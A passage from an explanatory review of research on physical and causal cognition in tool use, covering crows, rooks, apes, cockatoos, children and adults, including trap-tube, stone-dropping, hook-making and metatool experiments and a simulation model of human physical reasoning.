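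That conclusion was too quick. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) points out that an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. An animal that understands the trap may well therefore keep doing what has worked. Random choices would not have proved that Megan understood it either. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) adds that adult humans also fail critical controls of this kind.

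Amanda Seed and her colleagues designed a better test for rooks, which do not use tools in the wild. Their tube had two traps, one on each side of the food, and a stick already in place for the bird to pull. A trap sealed at the bottom with a black disc caught the food, and one sealed at the top let the food slide across. If a trap had no disc, the food fell through.

| Design | The two traps | Other change | Where the bird had to move the food |
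|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bottom sealed; top sealed | None | Across the top-sealed trap |
| B | Bottom sealed; open | None | Into the open trap |
| C | Top sealed; open | Plugs in both ends of the tube | Into the open trap |
| D | Top sealed; open | Tube lowered onto the shelf | Across the top-sealed trap |

Seven of the eight rooks learned to solve A or B within 30 to 140 trials and then solved the other immediately. They could have done this just by avoiding the disc at the bottom. Designs C and D have no such disc, and the disc at the top requires opposite responses, so no single visual cue works for both. Six of the seven birds performed at chance on these designs, but the seventh, a female, solved both within the 20 trials allowed for each. The original report, *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), suggests that she may have worked out an abstract rule without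 understanding any unobservable force.

Other results suggest that handling a tool makes the task harder. When a wider tube let great apes pull the food as well as push it, nine of ten preferred pulling. Three learned to avoid the trap in an average of 44 trials, and they ignored the trap when it was upside down. When Seed's team cut holes in the apparatus so that chimpanzees could move the food with their fingers, all eight solved the task. Chimpanzees also did much better at raking food across a table with a hole in it when they placed a single rake themselves than when they chose between two rakes already in position. With the single rake, 80% raked from the correct side on their first trial.

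*The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* offers an explanation for these improvements. A tool user must track the tool's position relative to the food and the food's position relative to the surface, and both may draw on the same limited attention. Children show a similar pattern. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning from other's mistakes?*, found that three- and four-year-olds had trouble with a trap tube that required a tool, but all eight of Seed's three-and-a-half-year-olds solved a trap box without one.

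Penn (2011), who shares Povinelli's scepticism, replies that the animals' success did not transfer to other tasks. The apes that learned to pull food past the trap failed when they had to push it, and only one of the finger-using chimpanzees passed C and D. But some success transferred. The finger-using chimpanzees rapidly solved a new apparatus of a different size, shape, colour and material, while only one of the inexperienced chimpanzees solved it within 150 trials. Three New Caledonian crows that had solved a trap tube then solved the trap table, which looks quite different.

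Those crows still failed when given a tube with two holes, only one of which had a base and could trap food. They did not switch from avoiding holes to avoiding the one with a base. Taylor infers that they understood the relation between food and holes but not gravity, which would have explained both cases.

### Stones in water

In Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher, a thirsty crow raises the water by dropping in stones. Researchers have turned this into a test in which food floats out of reach in a tube partly filled with water. A stone that sinks raises the level by *V*/*A*, where *V* is the stone's volume and *A* is the tube's cross-sectional area. A 6 cm³ stone in a 12 cm² tube raises the food by half a centimetre, so a bird that needs another 2 cm has to drop four stones, or eight in a tube with twice the area.

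In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave rooks this problem, with a worm as the reward. Scientific American (2009) reported that the birds seemed to work out quickly how many stones to use and which sizes worked best. New Caledonian crows did less well at first. Those in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) did not drop stones until they were trained to. They then learned to choose objects that worked, and some discarded bad ones before seeing any effect on the water.

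Each stone brings the food a little closer, so the bird gets a small reward for dropping it. Taylor and colleagues therefore tested the crows with an arbitrary link between the objects and the food, and the crows did not learn to choose the right objects. If they had been learning only from how often each object led to food, they should have learned both versions.

In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) gave crows several choices that should be easy for an animal that understands displacement. The crows dropped stones into water rather than sand and preferred sinking objects to floating ones, which displace less water for their size. They also preferred solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level to one with a low level. But they did not choose a narrow tube over a wide one,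 although each stone raises the water further in a narrow tube.

The crows also failed the U-tube task, in which food floats in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes. One of the wider tubes is connected to the food's tube, but an opaque base hides the connection. Stones dropped in the connected tube raise the food, while stones dropped in the other do not. The crows chose between the two wider tubes at random, whereas a person might guess that there is a hidden pipe.

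Logan and colleagues changed the equipment and found that New Caledonian crows could solve the U-tube task and distinguish between tubes of different volumes. They did not conclude that the crows had inferred a hidden mechanism. A bird could learn to use the correct tube by noticing that the food rises when stones drop into that tube. If so, the result also weakens the argument from arbitrary links, because the link between the tubes looks arbitrary to a bird that has no idea of a hidden pipe.

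### Povinelli's objection and the replies

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that animals can reason about relations they perceive, such as food lying beside a hole, and do not learn only by simple association. But they argue that only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of abstract causes. A person can use the idea of gravity to explain both why food drops into a trap and why a shelf needs brackets. On this view, a chimpanzee can learn what happens in each case without having any idea that connects them.

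Povinelli and Henley (2020) later made a more sweeping argument in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, based on a study of seven chimpanzees with about 17 years of experience in experiments. Food sat on a sliding block with an upright peg, and a rope was draped around the peg. If the rope was a closed loop, pulling one side could bring in the block. If it was untied, pulling one end usually made it slip off the peg, so the chimpanzee had to hold both ends. The chimpanzees succeeded in every trial with the loop. Only two of the seven succeeded in their first trial with the untied rope, but five had the skill by the fourth.

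Povinelli and Henley were impressed, but they argue that no result in this experiment could have shown abstract reasoning. A new task has to resemble something familiar for the animal to make sense of it, so the animal may succeed by relying on that resemblance. Another change to the task would raise the same problem.

If they are right, experiments like these cannot establish what animals understand. Povinelli's own cannot either, because an animal can fail through poor attention, an awkward tool or a harmless habit. Nor would people's success on the same tasks prove that they were reasoning abstractly. That would take other evidence, such as their explanations of what they did.

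Seed and colleagues reply that some experiments do distinguish knowledge about objects from learning about visual cues. In one, apes chose between two strings with food attached, one of which had a 5 cm gap. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos learned to pull the intact string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a broken string and an unbroken one to the lid, directly above the real ones. The copies showed which string was intact just as reliably, yet none of the 12 apes learned to use them in 100 trials. If the apes had only been learning to avoid a gap, they should have done almost as well with the copies.

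Young children had the same difficulty. Seed's team gave other children a covered version of the trap box, with stickers marking where the traps and barriers were. None of the three-and-a-half-year-olds solved it, and only half of the six-and-a-half-year-olds did. A sceptic can answer that evolution has prepared apes and children to notice gaps in real objects but not in pictures of them, which would explain the result without assuming they have any idea of connection.

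An experiment by Gema Martin-Ordas and Josep Call is harder to explain this way. They put food under one of two upturned cups without letting the ape see which, then slid each cup across a different hole in a platform. One hole was open and the other had a transparent cover, so food would have fallen out of a cup that crossed the open hole. From the first trial, the apes chose the cup that had crossed the covered hole more often than chance would predict. When the researchers kept both holes covered during the sliding and uncovered one afterwards, the apes had no preference. They were taking account of what had happened to the cups rather than just avoiding an open hole.

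Seed and colleagues conclude that Povinelli's distinction leaves out an intermediate level. An animal can know that solid things block other solid things, and apply this knowledge to objects that look different, without a concept of force. The evidence from apes fits this description better than either full human-like reasoning or learning about appearances alone.

Other replies concern how far these experiments generalise. Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition*, objects that seven captive chimpanzees, raised together in unusual conditions, cannot represent the species. Buckner, in *Review of Daniel J Povinelli, World without Weight*, doubts that questions such as whether chimpanzees understand weight have yes-or-no answers. Taylor sees no evidence so far that New Caledonian crows reason about unobservable causes, but thinks it is too early to say that they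 cannot. In one experiment, crows ignored weight when dropping objects on a platform, but in another they could judge an object's weight from how it moved in a breeze.

Researchers also still claim more understanding than the evidence supports. In *Development of cognition in corvids*, Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) write that rooks appear to understand the causal mechanisms of tools, and cite the two-trap experiment. Only one of the eight rooks in that experiment passed the most demanding tests.

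### Whether tool users understand more than other animals

If using tools required an understanding of physics, species that use tools should do better at physical problems generally. Irmgard Teschke and colleagues' 2011 experiment with woodpecker finches, described earlier, found no such advantage on problems that did not involve tools, such as using a movable perch to release food or opening a box with a lid.

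*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes a follow-up that compared woodpecker finches and New Caledonian crows with relatives that do not use tools. Small tree finches did as well as woodpecker finches, but New Caledonian crows did better than carrion crows on a physical problem. That difference may be related to tool making or to something else that differs between the two crow species. *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* adds that vervet monkeys did better than chimpanzees on a trap table, although wild vervets do not regularly use tools. A species' use of tools is therefore a poor guide to how well it understands physical problems.

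### Technical reasoning in people

People can often explain how a tool works, but they may not think about the explanation while using the tool. Colbourne and Auersperg note that researchers still debate how much human tool use depends on reasoning about physical effects and how much on knowing how to handle a tool.

The French psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues defend the technical reasoning hypothesis. It holds that a person who wants to drive in a nail works out that the job needs something hard and heavy, finds an object with those properties, and then plans a hand movement to suit. The rival account holds that practice leaves a memory of how to hold and move each familiar tool. Seeing a hammer brings back the hammering movement, so the user doesn't need to work out the mechanics again.

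Novel tools help separate the two accounts, because nobody has stored movements for them. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg asked people with damage to the left side of the brain to choose and use novel tools to lift cylinders. In 2009 he and Josef Spatt reported that damage to the left parietal lobe interfered with the use of both novel and familiar tools. The loss of stored movements would not explain the trouble with novel ones. John Hodges and colleagues found in 2000 that people with semantic dementia, who had lost much of their knowledge of familiar objects, could still solve problems with novel tools.

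Other patients provide evidence for the rival account. Laurel Buxbaum and her colleagues studied people who knew what objects were for but had trouble judging which ones are handled alike, such as a piano and a typewriter. Knowledge of hand movements therefore seems to be partly separate from knowledge of function. Osiurak replies that judging or miming a movement is an unusual task, and that people may do it badly for reasons that don't affect real tool use.

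Brain imaging suggests that both kinds of processing occur, in neighbouring regions. In a 2016 review of imaging studies, Emanuelle Reynaud and colleagues linked reasoning about how a tool acts on an object to area PF, in the left parietal lobe, and the relation between hand and tool mainly to a nearby groove, the intraparietal sulcus. In 2022 Giovanni Federico and colleagues found that the thickness of the cortex in area PF predicted people's scores on technical reasoning tests. Alexandre Bluet and colleagues reported in 2025 that the technical reasoning network is also active when people watch others make tools or teach tool making.

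These imaging results are correlations, and strokes often damage several neighbouring regions at once, so the results don't rule out stored movements. The work with novel tools is stronger evidence that people can reason about a tool's mechanics when they can't rely on memory, though they may do little of this reasoning with a familiar tool such as a hammer.

### A model of reasoning by simulation

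In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) propose a mechanism to explain how people who reason about mechanics find solutions so quickly. They test it with a computer game called Virtual Tools. Each puzzle is a two-dimensional scene in which the player has to get a red object into a green area. The player chooses one of three oddly shaped objects and places it in the scene, and the computer then simulates the physics. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player tries again.

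Their model, "Sample, Simulate, Update", starts with a physics engine and a preference for placing tools directly above or below objects that can move. It then repeats this loop:

1. **Sample.** Propose a tool and a position. Most proposals come from the model's current beliefs about which placements are promising, and some come from its starting preference, so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea.
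2. **Simulate.** Run the proposal four times in the physics engine, with random errors in the direction and force of collisions.
3. **Score.** Calculate the reward *R* = 1 − *d*/*d*₀. Here *d* is the closest the red object gets to the goal, averaged over the four simulations, and *d*₀ is the closest it would get with no tool.
4. **Act or keep thinking.** If the reward passes a threshold, try the placement in the game. If several proposals in a row fall short, try the best one so far.
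5. **Update.** After each simulated or real outcome, make high-scoring placements and others near them more likely in the next round.

In the puzzle Falling (A), a ball sits in a raised container and has to reach the ground. Suppose the ball stays 10 units from the goal without a tool (the distances here are invented). The model first runs four simulations of dropping a tool onto the container. The ball gets within 10, 10, 9 and 7 units of the goal, an average of 9, so the reward is only 0.1. The model gives this placement little weight and samples a position under the container. In these simulations the container tips over, and the closest distances are 0, 0, 0 and 2. The average is 0.5 and the reward is 0.95, so the model tries the placement in the game. If the ball just misses, the model updates its estimates and samples again, often close to the same spot.

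Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people online, each of whom played 14 of the first 20 puzzles. They solved 81% on average. People averaged 4.48 attempts per puzzle and the model 4.24. Puzzles that took people more attempts also tended to take the model more, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers then tested 50 new players on ten more puzzles without changing the model's settings, and the correlation rose to 0.85.

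Removing the starting preference or the simulations made the model less like people in both experiments, but the effect of removing the updates was clear only in the first. A deep reinforcement learning system that had trained on 4,500 similar puzzles but had no physics engine did barely better than chance, so practice did little to make up for being unable to predict what an untried action would do.

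People and the model can think differently even when they need similar numbers of attempts. In Falling (A), the model often found the solution from below quickly, while many people kept trying to tip the container from above. In another puzzle, many people quickly notice that a tool fits a hole suspiciously well. The model solved that puzzle only 10% of the time because it cannot judge a fit without running a simulation. It solved a different puzzle only 8% of the time because it could not work backwards from the goal to an intermediate step.

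*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reported that nobody had yet proposed a machine learning solution to the game. That review is now three years old, so it doesn't show what current AI systems can do. In a 2023 study, Kelsey Allen and colleagues used the game to compare people born with limb differences to people born with two hands. The groups did equally well overall, but the players with limb differences thought for longer before acting and needed fewer attempts. People's experience with their own hands may therefore affect how they balance thinking against trying things out, even in a game where everyone has the same actions available.

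## Making a tool when no found object will do

Virtual Tools players always have ready-made objects to choose from, but an animal may find nothing that works and have to make its own tool. It then needs a target form, which is some idea or rule about what the tool should be like, and a sequence of changes that will turn the material into that form. It also has to stop at the right point.

None of these changes earns a reward by itself. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* describes the difficulty as carrying out several unrewarded steps precisely while keeping the final goal in mind. Auersperg, Köck and colleagues (2018), in *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths*, add that failing to make a working tool wastes more time and effort than picking up the wrong one. This effort is useful to researchers because it gives a bird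 that makes its own tool a reason to fit it to the task. A bird that always chooses the longest stick on offer loses little, but a long tool can take more work to make than a short one.

### The hooked stick

New Caledonian crows are the only animals besides humans known to craft hooks in the wild. They start with a forked plant stem. One branch of the fork becomes the shaft of the tool, and a piece of the joint becomes the hook. The usual steps are:

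1. Choose a stem with a suitable fork.
2. Remove the material above and below the fork, in either order. This frees the branch with part of the joint still attached, which researchers call a basic tool.
3. Shape the hook by taking small pieces of wood off the joint with the bill.
4. In some cases, strip the bark from the hooked end and bend the shaft into a slight curve.

The first close observations suggested that crows vary this procedure very little. *The crafting of hook tools by wild New Caledonian crows* (Hunt and Gray, 2004) describes an adult and its dependent young making ten hooked tools, all by selecting, trimming and then sculpting at length. Hunt and Gray contrasted this with chimpanzees and woodpecker finches, which make wooden tools but do not sculpt them.

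A larger sample showed much more variety. Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015), in *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, gave wild-caught crows forked stems and logs with meat in drilled holes, and analysed 85 tools made by 18 birds. They distinguished cuts, in which the stem breaks where the crow is gripping it, from pulls, in which it breaks somewhere else. A crow can free a basic tool with two cuts, a cut and a pull, or one pull, and 16 of the 18 birds used pulls. Sometimes a single swift pull produced a distinctly hooked tool, which the crow used without shaping the hook.

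In those cases the plant already had most of the hook's shape, and the crow needed only to pick a good fork and pull. Klump and colleagues suggest that hook making began this way, and that the longer methods came later because they give more control over the hook and work on more kinds of plant. The crows also differed in how long they spent shaping the hook, so they don't stop after a fixed amount of work. The experiment did not test what makes a crow decide that its hook is finished.

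The material affects the procedure too. In a second experiment, the researchers gave seven crows eight stems each, ranging from green and flexible to woody and rigid. The birds made tools from 42 of the 56 stems, and 37 of these tools had hooks. They made fewer hooked tools from the most flexible and most rigid stems. When a crow started by breaking the stem above the fork, it always followed with a cut on the three softest grades and a pull on the four hardest. A difference in technique between two crows may therefore reflect the plants they had rather than what they know.

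Wild crows also make hooked tools without logs and stems supplied by an experimenter. For *Activity profiles and hook-tool use of New Caledonian crows*, Troscianko and Rutz (2015) fitted 19 crows with miniature cameras and got more than ten hours of usable film from ten of them. Only four of those ten used tools on film, but the footage included the first record of crows making hooked sticks under completely natural conditions. Another island species, the Hawaiian crow, also makes tools, at least in captivity. *Preliminary observations of tool-processing behaviour in Hawaiian crows Corvus hawaiiensis* (Klump, Masuda and colleagues, 2018) reports that many captive birds modified sticks before or while using them, and that some made tools from raw plant material.

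### The stepped pandanus tool

The crows' barbed *Pandanus* strips come in three designs. Wide tools are about 15 cm long and half a centimetre across, and narrow ones are about 23 cm long and half as wide. Stepped tools taper in one to four steps from a wide end, which the crow holds, to a thin working tip, so they are both sturdy and pointed.

*Direct observations of pandanus-tool manufacture and use by a New Caledonian crow* (Hunt and Gray, 2004) describes how a crow made a stepped tool 17.7 cm long. The crow began at the narrow end, nearer the trunk, and formed the tapered section while working outwards along the leaf, finishing with a rip. It then moved its bill past the end of this rip and cut in from the edge of the leaf to about the same depth. Finally, it ripped back towards the trunk until the two rips met and the tool came free.

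The depth of that second cut matters because the two rips have to meet. Holzhaider, Hunt and Gray (2010) observed in *The development of pandanus tool manufacture in wild New Caledonian crows* that young crows sometimes get this wrong. They cut and rip in a sensible order, but the rips do not line up, so the strip stays attached to the leaf. Another mistake is to make the second cut nearer the trunk than the first. The resulting strip has the outline of an adult's tool, but its barbs point towards the working tip instead of away from it, so they do not catch prey.

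A crow can keep improving a hooked stick after breaking it off, but it shapes a stepped tool while the tool is still part of the leaf. *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow* explains that each stepped tool leaves a matching outline, called a counterpart, in the leaf edge, so researchers can study the shapes of tools that crows made several years earlier.

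New Caledonian crows make different designs of pandanus tools in different areas, and researchers disagree about why. Some see no obvious link to local ecology and suspect that crows pass the designs on. *New Caledonian Crows' (Corvus moneduloides) Pandanus Tool Designs* (Hunt, 2014) reports qualitative evidence that the shapes may suit different functions.

### Betty's wire hook

In both of these cases, the crow makes a kind of tool that its species already makes. Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow in Oxford, became famous because she seemed to have invented a new kind. In an experiment, she and a male could choose a straight or a hooked wire to lift a small bucket of meat from a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

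In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) then gave the two birds only a straight piece of garden wire, 9 cm long, in a series of new trials. Betty got the food nine times with wire she had bent, and the male got it once with straight wire. The researchers set aside seven other trials in which a bird dropped the wire into the tube and could not get it back. Including those, Betty got the food with bent wire in nine of 17 trials, or just over half.

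Betty usually wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape at the base of the apparatus, or held it under her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. On average, she started bending the wire about 35 seconds into a trial and used the hook about six seconds after making it. She tried the straight wire first in all but one case. Her only known experience with pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Weir and colleagues noted that wild crows were not known to make hooks this way, and thought the method was unlikely to work on natural materials.

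Wild crows do bend their tools, however. In the experiment with 85 hooked sticks, ten of the 18 crows held the stick underfoot and bent the shaft with the bill, 45 times in all. Researchers later saw crows bend tools in the wild too. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) compared the movements with Betty's. One bird pressed its tools against a hard surface, and another wedged them in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done with the tape. The crows' favourite shrub is springy, so they have to bend a stem well past the curve they want. The same force applied to wire produces a sharp bend.

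Betty had lived in the wild before researchers caught her as a young bird, so she may have been following an existing routine for handling tools that happened to turn a wire into a hook. Rutz and colleagues point out that a simple control would have helped, a task in which the wire worked well without bending. Bending it anyway would have favoured the routine, while if she had left it straight, she would have seemed to be bending wire for a purpose.

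Other evidence suggests that she was responding to the task. In a later study she developed different techniques for strips of aluminium, adding a curve to straight ones and reducing it in U-shaped ones. Rutz and colleagues do not take this as proof of insight, because wild crows also adjust their bending to some extent. She usually tried the straight wire first, but this is also weak evidence of insight. She could have foreseen that a hook would work, or she could have begun bending, as crows sometimes do while foraging, because the tool was not working.

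Colbourne and Auersperg defend a more limited claim of invention. They argue that even if the bending movement was not new, Betty applied it to a new material and for a new purpose, since wild crows bend the shaft of a tool and make the hook by other means. Not all wild crows that make hooks bend their tools, either. This seems a fair account of what she did, but it is little evidence of what she understood. She had already used ready-made wire hooks on the same bucket, so she had at least seen the shape she needed.

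Species that do not make hooks in the wild now provide better evidence that an animal can invent one. Captive rooks made hooks from wire in another 2009 study by Bird and Emery, but wild rooks build nests and may bend materials to do it. Goffin's cockatoos don't build nests, and in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2017), three of them individually learned to bend straight wire into hooks. Experience with ready-made hooks had some effect but was not necessary. In the later study of orangutans, two of five made hooks spontaneously.

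### Making an object from memory

A maker may also model a new tool, from memory, on one it has already seen. Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues (2018), in *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, tested whether New Caledonian crows can do this. The researchers call the remembered form a mental template and compare it to the song a young bird hears and memorises before it can sing it.

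The researchers first trained eight wild-caught crows to drop pieces of paper into a vending machine that dispensed meat. The crows also practised tearing pieces from larger sheets, and at this stage pieces of any size earned a reward. Each bird then chose between ready-made cards measuring 40 by 60 mm and 15 by 25 mm, but only one size worked in the machine. Once the bird had learned which, the researchers replaced the cards with large sheets for it to tear up. After it had made 20 pieces, they trained it with the other size and repeated the test.

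During the test, half of the pieces earned a reward at random, so the birds could not learn the right size by trial and error while tearing, and they had no card to copy. Their pieces still averaged 2.47 times as much area after training with the large card as after training with the small one. Six of the eight birds made significantly different sizes in the two conditions, and the two that did not were both juveniles.

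The large card had 6.4 times the area of the small one, so most crows reproduced "larger" and "smaller" better than the actual sizes. An adult female called Emma made 40 pieces, six of which came off the sheet too long, and she shortened those six before putting them in the machine. Of the 40 finished pieces, 39 were closer in length and width to the rewarded card than to the other one. Her corrections are the best sign in these experiments that a bird was comparing its work with a remembered form and stopping when the two matched.

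Hooded crows, which are not specialised tool users, can also do this. Smirnova, Bulgakova and colleagues (2024), in *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template*, tested three of them with cards of the same sizes. In a preliminary test of colour, the birds had learned that only blue pieces worked and then received a blue sheet and a yellow one. Two tore only blue pieces, and the third tore 22 blue and two yellow. Rewards were again random during both tests. All three birds then passed the size test, though by very different margins:

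| Crow | Average piece after training with the small card (375 mm²) | Average piece after training with the large card (2,400 mm²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaz | 226 mm² | 1,875 mm² | 8.3 |
| Rodya | 681 mm² | 1,902 mm² | 2.8 |
| Joe | 839 mm² | 1,490 mm² | 1.8 |

Individual pieces varied a lot in size. After training with the large card, 15 of the 72 pieces were still smaller than the small card. Paper tears unpredictably, and none of these crows trimmed a piece after tearing it off. However, all three sometimes discarded a piece and tore another.

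The random rewards make it hard to explain these results without some memory of the cards. But the New Caledonian crows did not have to remember them for long, because they handled cards of the right size only 30 to 90 seconds before each test. A wild crow might have to remember its parents' tools for much longer. The birds also did not need to work out how a small or large card operated the machine, so a crow could pass these tests without understanding anything about tools.

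### Fitting a tool to the job

A maker that understands the job should change its design when the job changes. Auersperg and colleagues tested this with six captive Goffin's cockatoos. The birds made strips from cardboard sheets 20 cm long and had to push a strip through a hole in a transparent box to reach a piece of cashew. A cockatoo makes a strip by biting a row of marks parallel to the edge of the sheet and then cutting the strip free, so a longer strip takes more bites.

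The researchers varied the distance to the food in one task and the width of the hole in the other:

| Task | Trials in which the first tool inserted got the food |
|---|---|
| Food 4 cm away | 81% |
| Food 16 cm away | 68% |
| Hole 2 cm wide | 97% |
| Hole 1 cm wide | 7% |

The cockatoos often chewed along the full 20 cm, which always gave a long enough tool, and they did this more when the food was farther away. The strips they cut short averaged 11.9 cm for the near food and 13.4 cm for the far food. They therefore adjusted length in the right direction, but not precisely. A 5 cm strip would have been enough for the near food, and some strips for the far food were too short. The birds also threw away many strips without trying them. These averaged 5.8 cm when the food was near and 7.6 cm when it was far, so the birds seem to have judged some strips against the distance before using them.

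The cockatoos did not adjust the width of their strips. Only one bird, Fini, got food through the narrow hole. She was the only female and had the smallest beak, and the width of a cockatoo's strip depends largely on how far its beak reaches in from the edge of the cardboard. The males' strips averaged between 11.7 and 14.6 mm, too wide for a 10 mm hole. They could probably have made narrower ones, but only without using the part of the beak that steadies the sheet, and none of them found another method. This experiment cannot show whether they failed because the technique was awkward or because their inventiveness was limited.

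When New Caledonian crows had to make their own tools in Chappell and Kacelnik's study of tool diameter, they mostly broke off twigs that were thin enough for the hole. But when Gavin Hunt and colleagues gave two wild crows holes of different depths, their first tools were about the same length whatever the depth. Only their later tools were longer for the deeper holes. The crows may have started with a standard length and corrected it after failing, which requires much less foresight than planning the length.

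Other animals modify tools mainly by removing what they don't need. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire usually break a stick off a tree, adjust its length, and then remove the bark and leaves. Asian elephants swat flies with branches held in the trunk. In 2001 Benjamin Hart and colleagues reported giving 13 captive elephants branches that were too long for this, and eight of the elephants made a shorter switch. Their most common method was to stand on the main stem and pull off a side branch with the trunk. This is tool making by detachment, and it takes fewer steps than making a hooked stick, as crows do. The elephant can also feel immediately whether the branch is easy to swing, so it may not need to start with a detailed target form.

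### Children and the hook task

In 2011 Sarah Beck and colleagues adapted Betty's problem as a test for children. A small bucket with a sticker inside stood at the bottom of a narrow vertical tube, and the child had a straight pipe cleaner. The solution, which adults find obvious, is to bend one end of the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift the bucket by its handle.

Children of three to five consistently failed to think of making a hook. More children succeeded during the early school years, but most did not until about eight, when they performed at a mature level. They could recognise the right tool much earlier. When Beck's team offered children of four to seven a choice between a ready-made hook and a straight pipe cleaner, they chose the hook. Even the youngest could easily make a hook after an adult showed them how.

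Two later studies found similar results outside Western cities. In 2014 Mark Nielsen and colleagues compared children from Westernised urban backgrounds with children from remote Bushman communities in South Africa. Very few in either group invented a tool, and cultural background made no difference. In 2017 Karri Neldner and colleagues reported that children in a Western city and children in a remote Indigenous community performed equally well, and that both groups were more inventive when the useful feature of the material was visible from the start. The difficulty does not seem to come from a particular kind of upbringing.

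Researchers have ruled out some simple explanations for the children's failures. Letting children handle the materials beforehand did not help in Beck's original study. In 2011, Nicola Cutting and colleagues found that the children were not just stuck on a method that had worked before. Some children did repeat one wrong approach, but too few to account for the results. The researchers also found that worries about whether bending the pipe cleaner was allowed could not easily explain the failures.

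Cutting's team concluded that the problem is hard because it is "ill-structured", meaning that the child knows the starting point and the goal but has no information about how to get from one to the other. In 2014 they tested this with 110 children aged four to six, giving some of them parts of the answer. The older children could make a hook if they had both seen a finished one and handled the materials, but neither kind of help was enough alone. The younger ones failed even with both. The older children seem to have had trouble bringing the pieces of the solution to mind, while the younger ones seem to have been unable to put them together.

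Physical skill may also matter. Smirnova and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sonja Breyel and Sabina Pauen in which three-year-olds applied the right idea from one tool-making task to a similar one but mostly failed to shape the tool correctly. But Beck's youngest children easily made a hook after a demonstration, so children's difficulty shaping a tool probably depends on the material and the shape required.

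The experiments with children also help in judging those with birds, because they separate knowing the form of a tool from knowing how to produce it:

| Maker | Had it seen the target form? | Did it already know a way to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crow tearing card to size | Yes | Yes, it had practised tearing |
| Child after a demonstration | Yes | Yes |
| Betty | Yes, as ready-made wire hooks | Possibly, from bending sticks |
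| Child who has seen only a finished hook | Yes | No |
| Child with only a straight pipe cleaner | No | No |

Makers in the first two rows copy a design, while those in the last row have to invent one. Press accounts that contrast Betty's success with young children's failure usually use children from the last row, whose task is harder. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that she may simply have copied the ready-made hook from memory. It is fairer to compare her with Cutting's older children, who had also seen a hook and handled the material, and who often succeeded too.

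The cockatoos that bent wire without having used a ready-made hook are closer to the last row. However, they were adults with long experience of tool experiments and could improve over many trials, whereas a four-year-old usually gets one short attempt. These studies show that some birds can make a hook without an example to copy, but not that the birds are more inventive than children. A child who fails alone can learn the solution from a single demonstration.

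## Combining tools and keeping them for later

A crow that has finished a hooked stick can use it straight away to get food. Other problems take more steps to reach the food because one simple tool is not enough. The animal may have to use one tool to get another, use different tools in turn, or join pieces that are too short to work separately. It may also need to pick up a tool before it reaches the place where it will use it, which has led researchers to ask whether animals plan.

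### Using one tool to get another

In the usual laboratory task, food lies out of reach, and the stick at hand is too short to get it but long enough to pull in a longer stick. *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* lists three reasons this is hard. The animal has to recognise that a tool can act on something other than food, resist poking at the food with the short stick, and organise its actions so that one serves another. Chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and capuchins have spontaneously used two tools in sequence.

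New Caledonian crows can use three tools in a row to get food. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven captive crows on six tasks that required up to three tools. They cautioned that a crow could succeed without planning, for example by chaining. In chaining, a crow that has often got food with a long stick comes to value the long stick itself, and then the short stick it uses to reach the long one. It can respond to what it sees at each step without any idea of the whole sequence.

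Crows are worse at this kind of chaining when they cannot see the next step. For *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues therefore built a screen with compartments facing different ways, so that a crow could see into only one at a time. In the stick version, the crow started with a short stick. One compartment held a stone in a tube, another held a longer stick, and a third held meat in a box that only a stone would open. The crow had to ignore the longer stick, get the stone and drop it into the box. In the stone version, it had to use a stone to get a stick.

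Eleven crows began with the stick version. Four of them reached the pass mark of 16 correct trials out of 20 with no more than five errors, and one of these, Saturn, got all 20 right. Four more passed within 43 trials. The stone version was harder, and only four of the 11 passed it. In some trials of a second experiment, the crow could take its stone directly to the food, and the tools in the other compartments were useless. Four of eight crows, not including Saturn, learned to solve all three kinds of trial, but they needed between 25 and 69 trials.

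Gruber and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead. In the later tests, they counted a trial as a failure if a crow picked up a tool and inspected a compartment without using it there, so the birds had to decide where to go before they set off. The crows clearly remembered what was out of sight and used that memory to choose. It is less clear that most of them thought through the whole sequence. They had averaged about 31 errors in one training stage alone, and a crow that always starts with a stick and always needs the stone could learn to head for the stone. Saturn's perfect score is harder to explain this way.

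### Different tools in turn

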